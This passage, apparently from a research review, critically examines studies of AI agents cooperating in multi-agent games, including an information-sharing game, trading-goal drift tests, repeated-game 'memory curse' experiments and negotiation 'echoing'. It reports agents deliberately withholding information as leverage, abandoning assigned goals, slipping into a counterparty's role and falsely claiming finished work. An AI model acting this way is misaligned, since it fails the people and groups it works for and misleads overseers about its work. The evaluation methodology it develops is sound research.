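In the baseline condition, agents request information, answer requests and submit tasks themselves. In the automatic-request condition, software asks the listed holders for every missing piece of information in every round, while the agents decide whether to answer and when to submit. Yadav and colleagues attribute any remaining shortfall to agents withholding, delaying or falsifying information. In the automatic-fulfilment condition, software truthfully answers every request, while the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. Any shortfall in this condition should come from incompetence, such as asking too few holders or submitting a task in the wrong format.

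The researchers tested eight models, with five runs of each at baseline. The percentages are shares of the script's 204 tasks.

| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
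| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability. Guaranteeing answers to its agents' requests did not improve its output, but output nearly tripled when software made the requests for them. The agents then answered 93.8 per cent of requests and submitted 92.7 per cent of the tasks they could complete, so they were willing to share and knew how to finish, but had failed to ask for what they needed.

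OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini show the opposite pattern. All three scored above 90 per cent when software sent information for them and below 20 per cent when it requested information for them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but chose not to send information, or failed to. They make a stronger claim in the lay summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, where they write that many of the models refused to help and contrast "unwilling" models with "unable" ones.

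They also found almost no correlation (0.16) between baseline performance and general capability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. With only eight models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study could have missed a strong relationship in either direction. The more striking evidence is that o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3, the stronger model.

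### When automatic requests make things worse

Replacing an agent's own requests with perfect ones should not lower the group's output. If agents were simply withholding, they would leave the extra requests unanswered and output would stay about the same, as it roughly did with o3. But output fell from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent with o3-mini and from 38.6 to 18.6 per cent with GPT-5-mini. For these two models, the replacement must have done more than remove mistakes in asking.

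If asking and giving limited performance independently, a model's baseline share should be roughly the product of its two automated shares. For o3 the product is 0.152 × 0.949, or 14 per cent, and the actual share is 17 per cent. The product is also within ten percentage points of the actual share for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. But the actual share is much higher than the product for o3-mini (50 per cent against 16) and GPT-5-mini (39 per cent against 18).

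One possible cause is the volume of messages. At the start, the ten agents' tasks lack about 72 pieces in total, so each agent receives on average about seven automatic requests in the first round. The software repeats each request every round until the piece arrives, and as copies of a piece spread, more agents can be asked for it. For o3-mini, the combined number of requests and sends rose from roughly 450 to 820 per run, while completed tasks fell by two-thirds. A model that can handle a few requests may lose track of them, or of its own tasks, in a much longer prompt.

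The agents often failed to submit tasks that were ready to submit, which supports this explanation. With automatic requests, o3-mini submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, down from 95.4 per cent at baseline. Unwillingness to help cannot explain this, because submitting a task benefits the agent as well as the group. Even at baseline, o3 agents collected everything they needed for about 77 tasks per run but submitted only 34.

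The high scores with automatic fulfilment don't rule out overload either, because agents in that condition have no requests to answer. A model that asks and submits well on its own, but loses track when nine co-players also write to it, would score high with automatic fulfilment and low with automatic requests. Yadav and colleagues would classify it as unwilling. Sending also takes some skill, since a valid send must contain the recipient's exact name, the piece's exact name and its number.

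The share of requests that receive a truthful answer seems to measure willingness more directly. By this measure, o3-mini was one of the more helpful models at baseline, answering 94.6 per cent of requests, compared with 87.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.1 for o3 and 45.4 for GPT-5-mini. But a low rate doesn't always mean that an agent went without what it needed. If an agent asks three holders for the same piece and one sends it, two requests go unanswered but the agent has the piece. In a version of the game with clearer instructions, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 56.9 per cent of requests but completed 166 tasks, the highest score in any condition without automation. Counting how many needed pieces arrived, and how quickly, would avoid this problem.

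### What the agents wrote

With its moves, every agent had to submit private thoughts explaining its strategy, which co-players could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts from 45 runs for predefined word patterns. Their "hard defection" category covered explicit withholding, talk of leverage or bargaining chips, and phrases about securing one's own tasks first. It excluded phrases such as "wait for" because an agent that was just expecting a reply might use them.

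Hard defection language appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's private thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, 2.7 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's and 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's. Yadav and colleagues say this analysis confirms that the models they class as unwilling failed deliberately. The evidence supports that for o3, and perhaps for some of GPT-5-mini's failures, but not for o3-mini, which almost never used such language.

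An agent can withhold information deliberately because it misunderstands the rules. In one published example, o3 planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need". But agents keep a copy of whatever they send, so o3 would have lost nothing by sending it. The sample prompt in the appendix doesn't mention this rule and describes sending as a "transfer", although an agent could work it out by checking its own holdings afterwards. In another example, o3 wrote that "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip". The prompt uses "value" for the number a piece contains, such as a sales figure, and a piece with a higher number is worth no more than any other. So o3 may have withheld on purpose because it had misunderstood the rules. Adding the sentence "You keep a copy of everything you send" to the prompt would be an easy test, but Yadav and colleagues do not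 report trying it.

The paper reports that o3 used market terms such as "trade" and "leverage" 27.1 times per thousand words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It describes this language as spontaneous because the game has no market. However, the prompt shows a board with every agent's revenue in dollars, which invites comparison. Trading talk can also spread from one agent to another. The appendix's sample mid-game prompt is full of offers to swap, and an agent that reads them may reasonably conclude that swapping is the custom.

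Word patterns can misclassify an agent's intent. The pattern for "leverage" would also match a plan to leverage the public directory, and a search for "withhold" can't distinguish a plan to withhold from a promise not to. Yadav and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They also quote Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan to fulfil requests first "to build goodwill" as an example of cooperation, though an agent that expects favours in return might write the same thing. The reply format in the prompt puts the actions before the private thoughts, so the thoughts may justify a move the model has already written down. This adds to the general doubt about whether such text reveals an action's real cause.

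### Three remedies as tests of the diagnosis

If the diagnosis is right, unwilling models should improve when given a reason to help, and incompetent ones should improve when given clearer directions. Yadav and colleagues tried three changes, all much smaller than adding a contract or a mediator. The first was a protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second was a sharing bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's revenue, for each piece of information sent truthfully. The third, which they call limited visibility, hid the other agents' revenues.

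| Model | Hard defection language | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
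| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

The last three columns show the change in completed tasks from baseline. Of the three models classed as unwilling, only o3 gained more from the bonus than from the protocol. GPT-5-mini doubled its output with the protocol, and the bonus helped o3-mini less than either of the other changes. Yadav and colleagues classed GPT-5-mini as limited by cooperation in the automation experiment, but they cite its gain from the protocol as an example of how clear directions help models limited by competence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of inability, gained only 20.6 per cent from the protocol, and the error margins around its two scores overlap.

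Results from the protocol can't distinguish between the two causes, because it covers asking, sending and submitting together. It might help GPT-5-mini by reminding it to answer requests, by improving how it asks, or both. Testing the instructions for each step separately would show which one mattered.

The bonus has a similar weakness. It rewards sending but also signals that sending is desirable, which could correct an agent that believed it was giving something away. If agents count bonuses as part of the system's revenue, the bonus strengthens the group's reason to share as well as the individual's. The improvement in o3 is also odd for a model whose only problem was unwillingness. The number of tasks it could complete rose from about 77 to 129 per run, as expected if agents shared more. But the proportion it submitted also rose, from 44.6 to 77.4 per cent, although the bonus paid nothing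 for submitting. About half of o3's gain came from finishing its own work, perhaps because agents that stopped bargaining had fewer exchanges to keep track of.

Hiding revenues was the least controlled change, because the researchers also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its earlier private thoughts. GPT-4.1-mini's output rose from 12 tasks to 25, perhaps because it stopped comparing itself with others or because it coped better with a shorter prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's decline from 132 tasks to 112 may be noise, since the lower figure has a margin of error of 22 tasks.

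Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used a better design to study a related effect. They placed nine to 25 agents from up to five families of open models in two cooperative games and a reasoning test, and varied what the agents knew about one another. When agents could see each co-player's family, they split into groups that preferred their own label, although the task gave them no reason to. Removing the labels ended the split. When the researchers shuffled the labels or used arbitrary ones, the groups followed whatever label was shown, so real differences between the models could not have been the cause. The revenue board could be tested in the same way, since shuffling its figures would keep the prompt the same length while making the comparison it offers meaningless.

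### Figures that do not match

Some of the figures Yadav and colleagues publish for the same ten-agent, 20-round game are inconsistent, and the differences are large enough to affect the conclusions.

| Model | Tasks per run in the main results | Tasks per run beside the coding of private thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 113.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 156.4 |
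| o3 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

If the correct baseline for o3-mini were 27.2, the model would have done worse than o3 and would show no drop under automatic requests. The higher figure is more plausible, because o3-mini completed 55 tasks in games of ten rounds and 155 in games of 30. The private thoughts may therefore come from a different set of runs, and if so, the 0.1 per cent figure doesn't apply to the games in the main results.

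For DeepSeek-R1, the same check supports 156.4, the figure given beside the private thoughts. The model completed 76 tasks in ten rounds and 215 in 30, so 93.5 in 20 rounds looks too low. Measured against 156.4, the protocol's gain shrinks from 78 per cent to 6 per cent. GPT-5-mini's gains would fall to 38 per cent for the protocol and 21 per cent for the bonus, though the protocol would still help more than the bonus.

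A change of formula also affects the comparison between games with ten and 20 agents. Yadav and colleagues report that nearly every model submitted a much smaller share of its ready tasks with 20 agents, with o3-mini falling from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent. But each model's 20-agent figure equals completed tasks divided by 400, the theoretical limit for a game of that size, while the ten-agent figures are shares of the tasks that agents could complete. If completed tasks are divided by the theoretical limit for each game size, o3-mini falls much less, from 51.4 to 46.8 per cent, and o3 rises slightly.

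The sample mid-game prompt is also inconsistent. According to its notifications, the agent has received the last piece it needs for its second task, but that piece is missing from its list of holdings. The sample may be only an illustration, but if real prompts contained such errors, some agents may have failed to submit ready tasks because the scaffold gave them incorrect information.

### Evidence from later models

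All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the game with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether current models would bargain as o3 did.

The closest test of newer models, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), examined whether agents leave useful work where others can find it. Agents that depended on one another's results had access to a shared store, which the prompt described as being for their own convenience. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano wrote an intermediate result into it every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in nine of 50 trials and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. All four models read a partner's result when one was available. Whether a model shared did not depend on whether it was one of its company's cheaper or more expensive models. The agents that didn't share were not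 withholding results, since nobody had asked them to share. The researchers suggest that evaluators should measure the ability to coordinate on request separately from the habit of sharing.

Capability did matter in a study by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*. They split the information needed for a task between two copies of a model and compared the pair's score with that of a single copy that had everything:

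collaboration tax = solo score with all the information − score of the pair.

The reference player here is a single copy of the model, so the comparison accounts for how well each model can solve the problem at all. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest models lost about half of their solo success when paired, and stronger models lost less. Agents in the failing pairs invented facts, didn't ask their partner for missing ones, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions addressing these four failures recovered a substantial part of the loss.

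These are failures of skill, and they became rarer as models improved. In Yadav and colleagues' information game, however, better models did not reliably do better. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues gave each pair a single shared score, so neither agent had its own revenue to compare or protect. Running the information game again while showing agents only the group's total would test this.

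### Applying the test to another game

The same method can work elsewhere, with changes to avoid the problems above. For example, it could be used in a simulated warehouse where ten agents assemble orders and each can reach the parts in only one aisle. To complete an order, an agent has to ask others to fetch parts.

1. **Make help free and check that the agents know it.** Fetching a part should not use up the helper's turn or stock. Before play starts, ask each agent what it would lose by fetching one, and correct the prompt if it answers wrongly.

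2. **Run a reference player under the agents' own constraints.** The script should wait its turn and receive messages with the same delay as the agents. Report its policy along with its score, and look for a better policy before calling the score a ceiling.

3. **Record where each order stops.** The agent may not ask for a part, the holder may not fetch it, or the agent may have every part and not ship the order. Count the parts that arrive instead of the requests that get an answer.

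4. **Test one agent among scripted co-players.** Start with co-players that always help and never ask for anything, which shows whether the agent can ask and ship. Then have them make a few requests per round, and later many. With scripts in the other nine places, one model's poor play can't starve its own copies of parts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) offers a finer breakdown for games that turn on messages: whether the permitted format can carry the necessary information, whether the sender picks the relevant facts, and whether the recipient uses them correctly.

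5. **Check that automation never lowers the score.** If it does, the new condition has made the game harder in some way. Find out how before drawing a conclusion about the agent's motives.

6. **Change only the reason to help.** In one version, pay a small bonus for fetching a part that a co-player needs. In another, add a notice of the same length stating that fetching is free and helps the group. An agent that misunderstood the rules should respond to the notice, while an unwilling one should respond mainly to the bonus.

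The combined results then point to different causes:

| What the agent does | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Asks for too few parts or leaves finished orders unshipped, even when everyone helps | Inability to do its own part of the work |
| Helps when requests are few and stops when they pile up | Overload |
| Starts helping once the prompt states that fetching is free | Misunderstanding of the rules |
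| Handles many requests when paid, knows that help is free, and refuses without the bonus | Unwillingness |

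## Testing whether an agent has lost its goal

An agent that is able and willing to help can still fail its group if it stops pursuing the group's goal. Smith and colleagues named distraction as a common weakness in the Concordia logs. To call a failure goal loss, an investigator has to show that the agent pursued the goal at first and later stopped.

### Four ways to lose a goal

A designer usually states the goal in a sentence or two at the top of the prompt. In the pond example, the agent is told to maximise the group's catch over twelve months, and by month nine that instruction is followed by pages of catches and conversation. The agent may give the goal too little weight because it is so far back in the text. It may follow recent messages or moves instead, for example by overfishing because three others just did. It may take on a co-player's role or aim, as when a fisher starts arguing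 on behalf of the merchant who buys the fish. Or it may focus on a subtask, such as drawing up a catch schedule, and lose track of the goal the subtask was meant to serve.

| What may have happened | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A long history has buried the instruction | Repeat the instruction just before the agent's move | The agent returns to the goal, and a neutral sentence of the same length has no such effect |
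| Recent messages or moves outweigh the instruction | Shorten the history, or change its content and keep its length | The agent recovers when the content changes, even at full length |
| The agent has adopted a partner's role or aim | Replace the partner with a script that states only facts and offers | The agent keeps its role with the script and loses it with the original partner |
| A subtask has replaced the goal | Complete the subtask for the agent and watch what it does next | The agent carries on with the subtask |

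The easiest test is to pause mid-game and ask the agent what it is trying to achieve. Asking also reminds the agent of its goal, so the investigator should copy the game, ask in the copy and let the original continue. If the agent names the wrong goal, that is good evidence of goal loss. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the agent has kept its goal, because an agent can state its goal and still make moves that don't serve it.

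Shortening the history is also an imperfect test, because it removes evidence about the partner's behavior as well as text. An agent that sees only the last two rounds can't retaliate for a defection ten rounds ago. If it starts cooperating again, it may be only because it no longer sees the defection, and it may never have lost its goal.

### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal loss by giving an agent one goal and surrounding it with reasons to pursue another. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instruction at the top, tells it for example to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Some of the shares on offer serve that goal and others serve the competing goal of profit. If φ is the proportion of the available budget that the agent puts into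 shares that serve its assigned goal, then

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test).

The baseline is a run by the same agent without pressure or earlier history. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares at baseline and 60 per cent in the test, its drift score is 0.2. The comparison keeps ordinary bad stock-picking from counting as drift. However, the researchers set negative differences to zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, so random variation alone can produce a small positive score.

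In one setting, the agent received news of competitors' success and emails from dissatisfied colleagues, but no order to change its goal. After 30 trading quarters, four models from 2024 had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. A firmer system prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. Under the plain prompt, then, some agents may have thought a colleague's objection was a legitimate reason to compromise. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example towards pension funds. This also suggests that some agents remembered their instruction and were weighing a request against it.

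A second setting tested whether a subtask can replace the goal. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of profit-seeking, which took up more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right shares after the switch but often failed to sell the old ones. Arike and colleagues scored this failure separately as drift through inaction, which an investigator who checked only new purchases would have missed.

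The researchers also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its assignment, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. For these models, the answers identified the agents that had drifted, but could not show when they had drifted because the question came after the last move.

### Distance or habit

To test whether agents drifted because of the long gap between the instruction and the decision, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model and measure, so the gap alone was not enough to cause the original drift.

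In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless strings. The more of these strings an agent saw in its history, the more it drifted. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. An agent that copied the strings also could not call the trading tools, so it got the maximum drift score without pursuing any rival goal.

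*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. Each newer model then continued for ten steps from the record of one GPT-4o mini run that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. This matters for teams in which one agent takes over another's work, but the result is based on one inherited record and ten runs per model.

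Some of the drift came from uncertainty about what the instruction covered. When the prompt did not mention existing holdings, GPT-5-mini failed to follow the profit goal fully after taking over. When the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held, the model followed the goal consistently. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. It is therefore useful to test a clarified instruction as well as a repeated one. If only the clarified version helps, the agent still had its goal but had misread it.

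Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The new instruction was short, current and unambiguous, so the models that kept pursuing profit must have been influenced more by the record of their own actions, whether they missed the change or noticed it and stayed consistent with that record. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the strength of the effect of an inherited history depended on the environment, as the researchers found when they tried a simulated emergency room.

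### The Memory Curse

The trading agents faced scripted messages. In a repeated game, the history also contains evidence about a co-player who can retaliate, and an agent that ignored this evidence would play badly. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents see more of that history.

They tested seven open models: two from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B), two from Meta (Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B), and Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. Besides a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game, these were:

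- **The Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Equal claims are paid in full. Otherwise both players get the lower claim, with 2 points added for the player who made it and 2 deducted from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- **The Trust Game.** Both players earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. The first player can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator, but the second player would earn only 6 that way.

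Each prompt showed the results of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran every combination three times with a request to reason in writing before choosing and three times with an order to output only the move. They always told the agent that another round would follow with 99 per cent probability and that the goal was to maximise total payoff in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 200, mutual defection 100 and defecting against a cooperator 300. The formula for repeated play gives a threshold of (300 − 200) / (300 − 100), or one half, for the probability of another round. The 99 per cent in the prompt was far above this, so cooperation was the better policy against a partner who would punish defection.

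The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in some of the games.

| Model and game | Written reasoning | 1 round visible | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | No | 99.1 | 96.8 | 58.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
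| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | Yes | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | Yes | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, public goods | Yes | 100 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 |

Liu and colleagues found that when models reasoned in writing, a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They call this the memory curse. Some of the declines were slight. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game, for example, fell from 37.8 per cent with two visible rounds to 34.8 per cent with 80. No model is simply immune, as the two Trust Game rows for Llama-3.3-70B show.

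In the researchers' explanation, an agent occasionally defects by chance and its co-player retaliates. Agents that see only the last two rounds soon stop seeing this exchange, but agents that see the last 80 keep seeing it, along with any further retaliation. They then reason less about the future benefits of cooperation and settle into defection.

The evidence for the last step comes from counting words in more than 378,000 reasoning texts. In GPT-OSS-20B's texts, cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand as the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80. Defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" also fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9, so suspicious language did not increase in absolute terms. But the change in vocabulary may be a result of the defection, since an agent that has already decided to defect has little reason to write about mutual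 benefit. The count is also crude. For example, a separate list of backward-looking terms includes "consistently", which an agent might use to praise a partner who has always cooperated.

Liu and colleagues therefore tried to change the reasoning directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 texts from the public-goods game, selected for forward-looking reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game, which was not in the training texts. The filter ignored the final move, but 98 per cent of the texts that passed it ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever the circumstances. Playing it against a partner that always defects would show whether it had learned to look ahead or only to cooperate.

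### Forgetting, distrust or imitation

GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell even though the prompt in every round told the agents to think of the long run. Their poor long-run payoffs make the fall look like goal loss, but the prompts were short by the standards of the trading studies, probably no more than about 3,000 tokens even when they showed 80 rounds.

However, the prompt stated the goal before the history, and the version without written reasoning did not repeat it afterward. Moving the goal statement to the end of the prompt would be a simple test, but Liu and colleagues do not report trying it.

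Their most informative control still showed the models 80 rounds of history but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. In the Trust Game, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent, Gemma-3-12B's from 9.5 to 84.0 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 3.4 to 36.3. GPT-OSS-20B never got above 28.7 per cent in this game when it reasoned in writing about a real history. Because the goal was as far from the decision as before, the length of the history could not have caused the fall in cooperation in this game. A similar control in the Traveler's Dilemma supported the same conclusion. The researchers ran no such control for the drop from 99.1 to 25.3 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

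The two remaining explanations are distrust and imitation. An agent may read 80 rounds of defection as evidence that its partner will defect again, or it may continue the sequence as it would continue any text. The invented records can't distinguish between these explanations, because they changed both players' moves at once. The reasoning texts contain examples that fit each. In round 256 of the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B described a partner who kept defecting, mentioned its own payoff and concluded that no change was warranted. In round 500 of the public-goods game, GPT-OSS-20B copied the last line of the history and repeated its move.

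Distrust would still be a weak reason for Gemma to keep defecting. Two players stuck in mutual defection earn 4 points each per round in the Trust Game, and they would earn 10 each if they restored cooperation. A player who offers to cooperate loses at most 4 points if the partner defects. After any round, an agent that believes the prompt should expect about 99 more, so restoring cooperation would gain it roughly 6 × 99 = 594 points. An offer is therefore worth making if it has more than a 0.7 per cent chance of working, and even ten offers in a row need only about a 7 per cent chance. An agent that cares about the long run should keep offering to cooperate occasionally. Gemma still had a goal, but it seems to have pursued it one round at a time.

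The researchers also paired agents with different memories. In the public-goods game, one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a memory of two rounds cooperated 37.7 per cent of the time, while its two partners with memories of 80 rounds cooperated 5.0 per cent of the time. All three were in the same game, so a worse set of partners can't explain the whole difference. The Trust Game result is weaker evidence because the short-memory agent played first and the long-memory agent played second. These roles have different payoffs, which may account for part of the gap.

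Separating distrust from imitation would take invented histories in which the two players behave differently:

| What the visible rounds show | A distrustful agent | An agent that copies its own past moves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperated and its partner defected | Defects | Cooperates |
| The agent defected and its partner cooperated | Cooperates, unless it wants to exploit the partner | Defects |

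The same method could show why Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Its copies never defected, so no agent had to respond to a defection. Adding a few defections to the record would show whether the model would keep cooperating after them or had cooperated only because there were none.

Liu and colleagues also argue that written reasoning makes the curse worse. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and equal in seven, so the claim holds as a tendency. But some of the underlying figures look wrong. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 79.2 per cent of the time in the public-goods game when three rounds were visible, and never at the other eight history lengths. Several other models' cooperation rates without reasoning also jump or dip at exactly three rounds, to values close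 to their rates with reasoning. Some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

### Taking the partner's side

In conversation, an agent can also lose its goal by slipping into the other party's role. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (*Echoing*, 2025) named this failure echoing and looked for it in more than 2,500 conversations. In most of them, a customer agent and a seller agent negotiated over a hotel room, a car or a supply contract. Each agent had private instructions and a private rule for scoring the result. In one example, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

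A model judge read each completed conversation and flagged an agent as echoing if its language, perspective or aims belonged to the other side. The judge agreed with human readers in 91.1 per cent of the 150 conversations they checked. Echoing appeared in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the type of deal, and was more common on the customer's side. It usually began after seven or more turns. Models that reasoned before replying echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 37.7 per cent for the others, and letting them reason more made no difference.

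The usual measure of success, the share of conversations that end in a deal, would have hidden the problem, because about 93 per cent of them did. In a cooperative game, a merchant that adopts the buyer's view might even be praised for its generosity. The judge's echoing label does not prove that an agent has lost its goal. A customer agent that once writes "we would be happy to offer you breakfast" has confused its role, but may still hold out for a low price. Comparing the terms that echoing and non-echoing agents obtained in the same scenario would show whether echoing led to worse terms.

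Echoing can also start in the scaffold. If the code joins all previous messages into one text without making clear who wrote what, the agent may continue in whichever voice comes next. *SPASM* (2026) compared this approach with its own method of building the history, using the same models and characters. Echoing was frequent with simple joining, and the paper reports that its own method eliminated it. An investigator should therefore check how the prompt labels each speaker before attributing echoing to the model. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that stronger instructions about whose interests to represent reduced echoing without ending it, while requiring replies in a structured format lowered the rate to 9 per cent.

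To find out what the agent is reacting to, the investigator can then replace the seller with a script that offers the same rooms at the same prices, without sales talk. If the customer agent keeps to its role with the script but loses it with the original seller, the seller's language is the likely cause. If it loses its role with both, the investigator should look at the agent's instructions or the kind of role it was given. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that models have learned the company's side of such conversations better than the customer's.

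### Groups left running for days

Agents have more chances to lose their goal on longer projects. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers work towards a shared goal, some models left the assigned task for side projects. A side project may be a subtask that the agent keeps working on after it has stopped serving the goal. Suppose a group is organising an event and one agent spends three days perfecting a spreadsheet for the guest list. If the agent can explain how the spreadsheet helps and stops once someone else supplies a finished one, it planned badly but still had the goal. If it keeps improving the spreadsheet, the subtask has replaced the goal. The agent's own progress reports are a poor substitute for this test, because agents sometimes claim to have finished work that they haven't done.

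Emergence AI's *Emergence World* is a more extreme case. It placed agents in five simulated towns for up to 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions in each town. Four towns ran on a single model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models. The agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, governing themselves and committing arson, and they had to take certain actions to get the energy they needed to survive.

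The town run on GPT-5-mini recorded two crimes, compared with 683 in the Gemini 3 Flash town. But it lasted seven days because, as Fortune (2026) put it, the agents forgot to prioritise their own survival. A low crime count is weak evidence of cooperation when the agents are failing to keep themselves alive.

Forgetting is only one possible explanation. The agents may have known that they needed energy but not which of their many tools would provide it. They may have planned to get some later and misjudged how long they had. Or they may have put meetings and conversation first because the prompt gave those more space. Asking copies of the agents on the third day what they needed to do to survive would show whether they didn't know or knew and failed to act. If they knew, the town could be restarted from that day with the energy rule repeated before every move. Survival would then suggest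 that the agents had lost track of the rule amid their other activities. If the town still died, poor planning or a low priority on survival would be more likely.

The published evidence can't support such distinctions yet. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration several times and the general pattern stayed the same, but its figures come from a single run of each, which it calls representative. The company also built the platform, conducted the study and chose the runs, so an independent replication would be more useful than further detail about the original towns.

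## Overuse of a shared resource: greed or lack of foresight

An agent that keeps its goal in mind can still ruin a shared resource. In the pond example, five players who take 12 fish each instead of 10 empty the pond in the third month. Two extra fish per player do so much damage because the shortfall doubles each month along with the fish. If the group takes 50 + e fish a month, the stock at the start of month t is

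S_t = 100 − 2e(2^(t−1) − 1)

until there are too few fish left to fill the next catch. With e = 1, a single fish too many across the whole group, the pond is empty in the sixth month.

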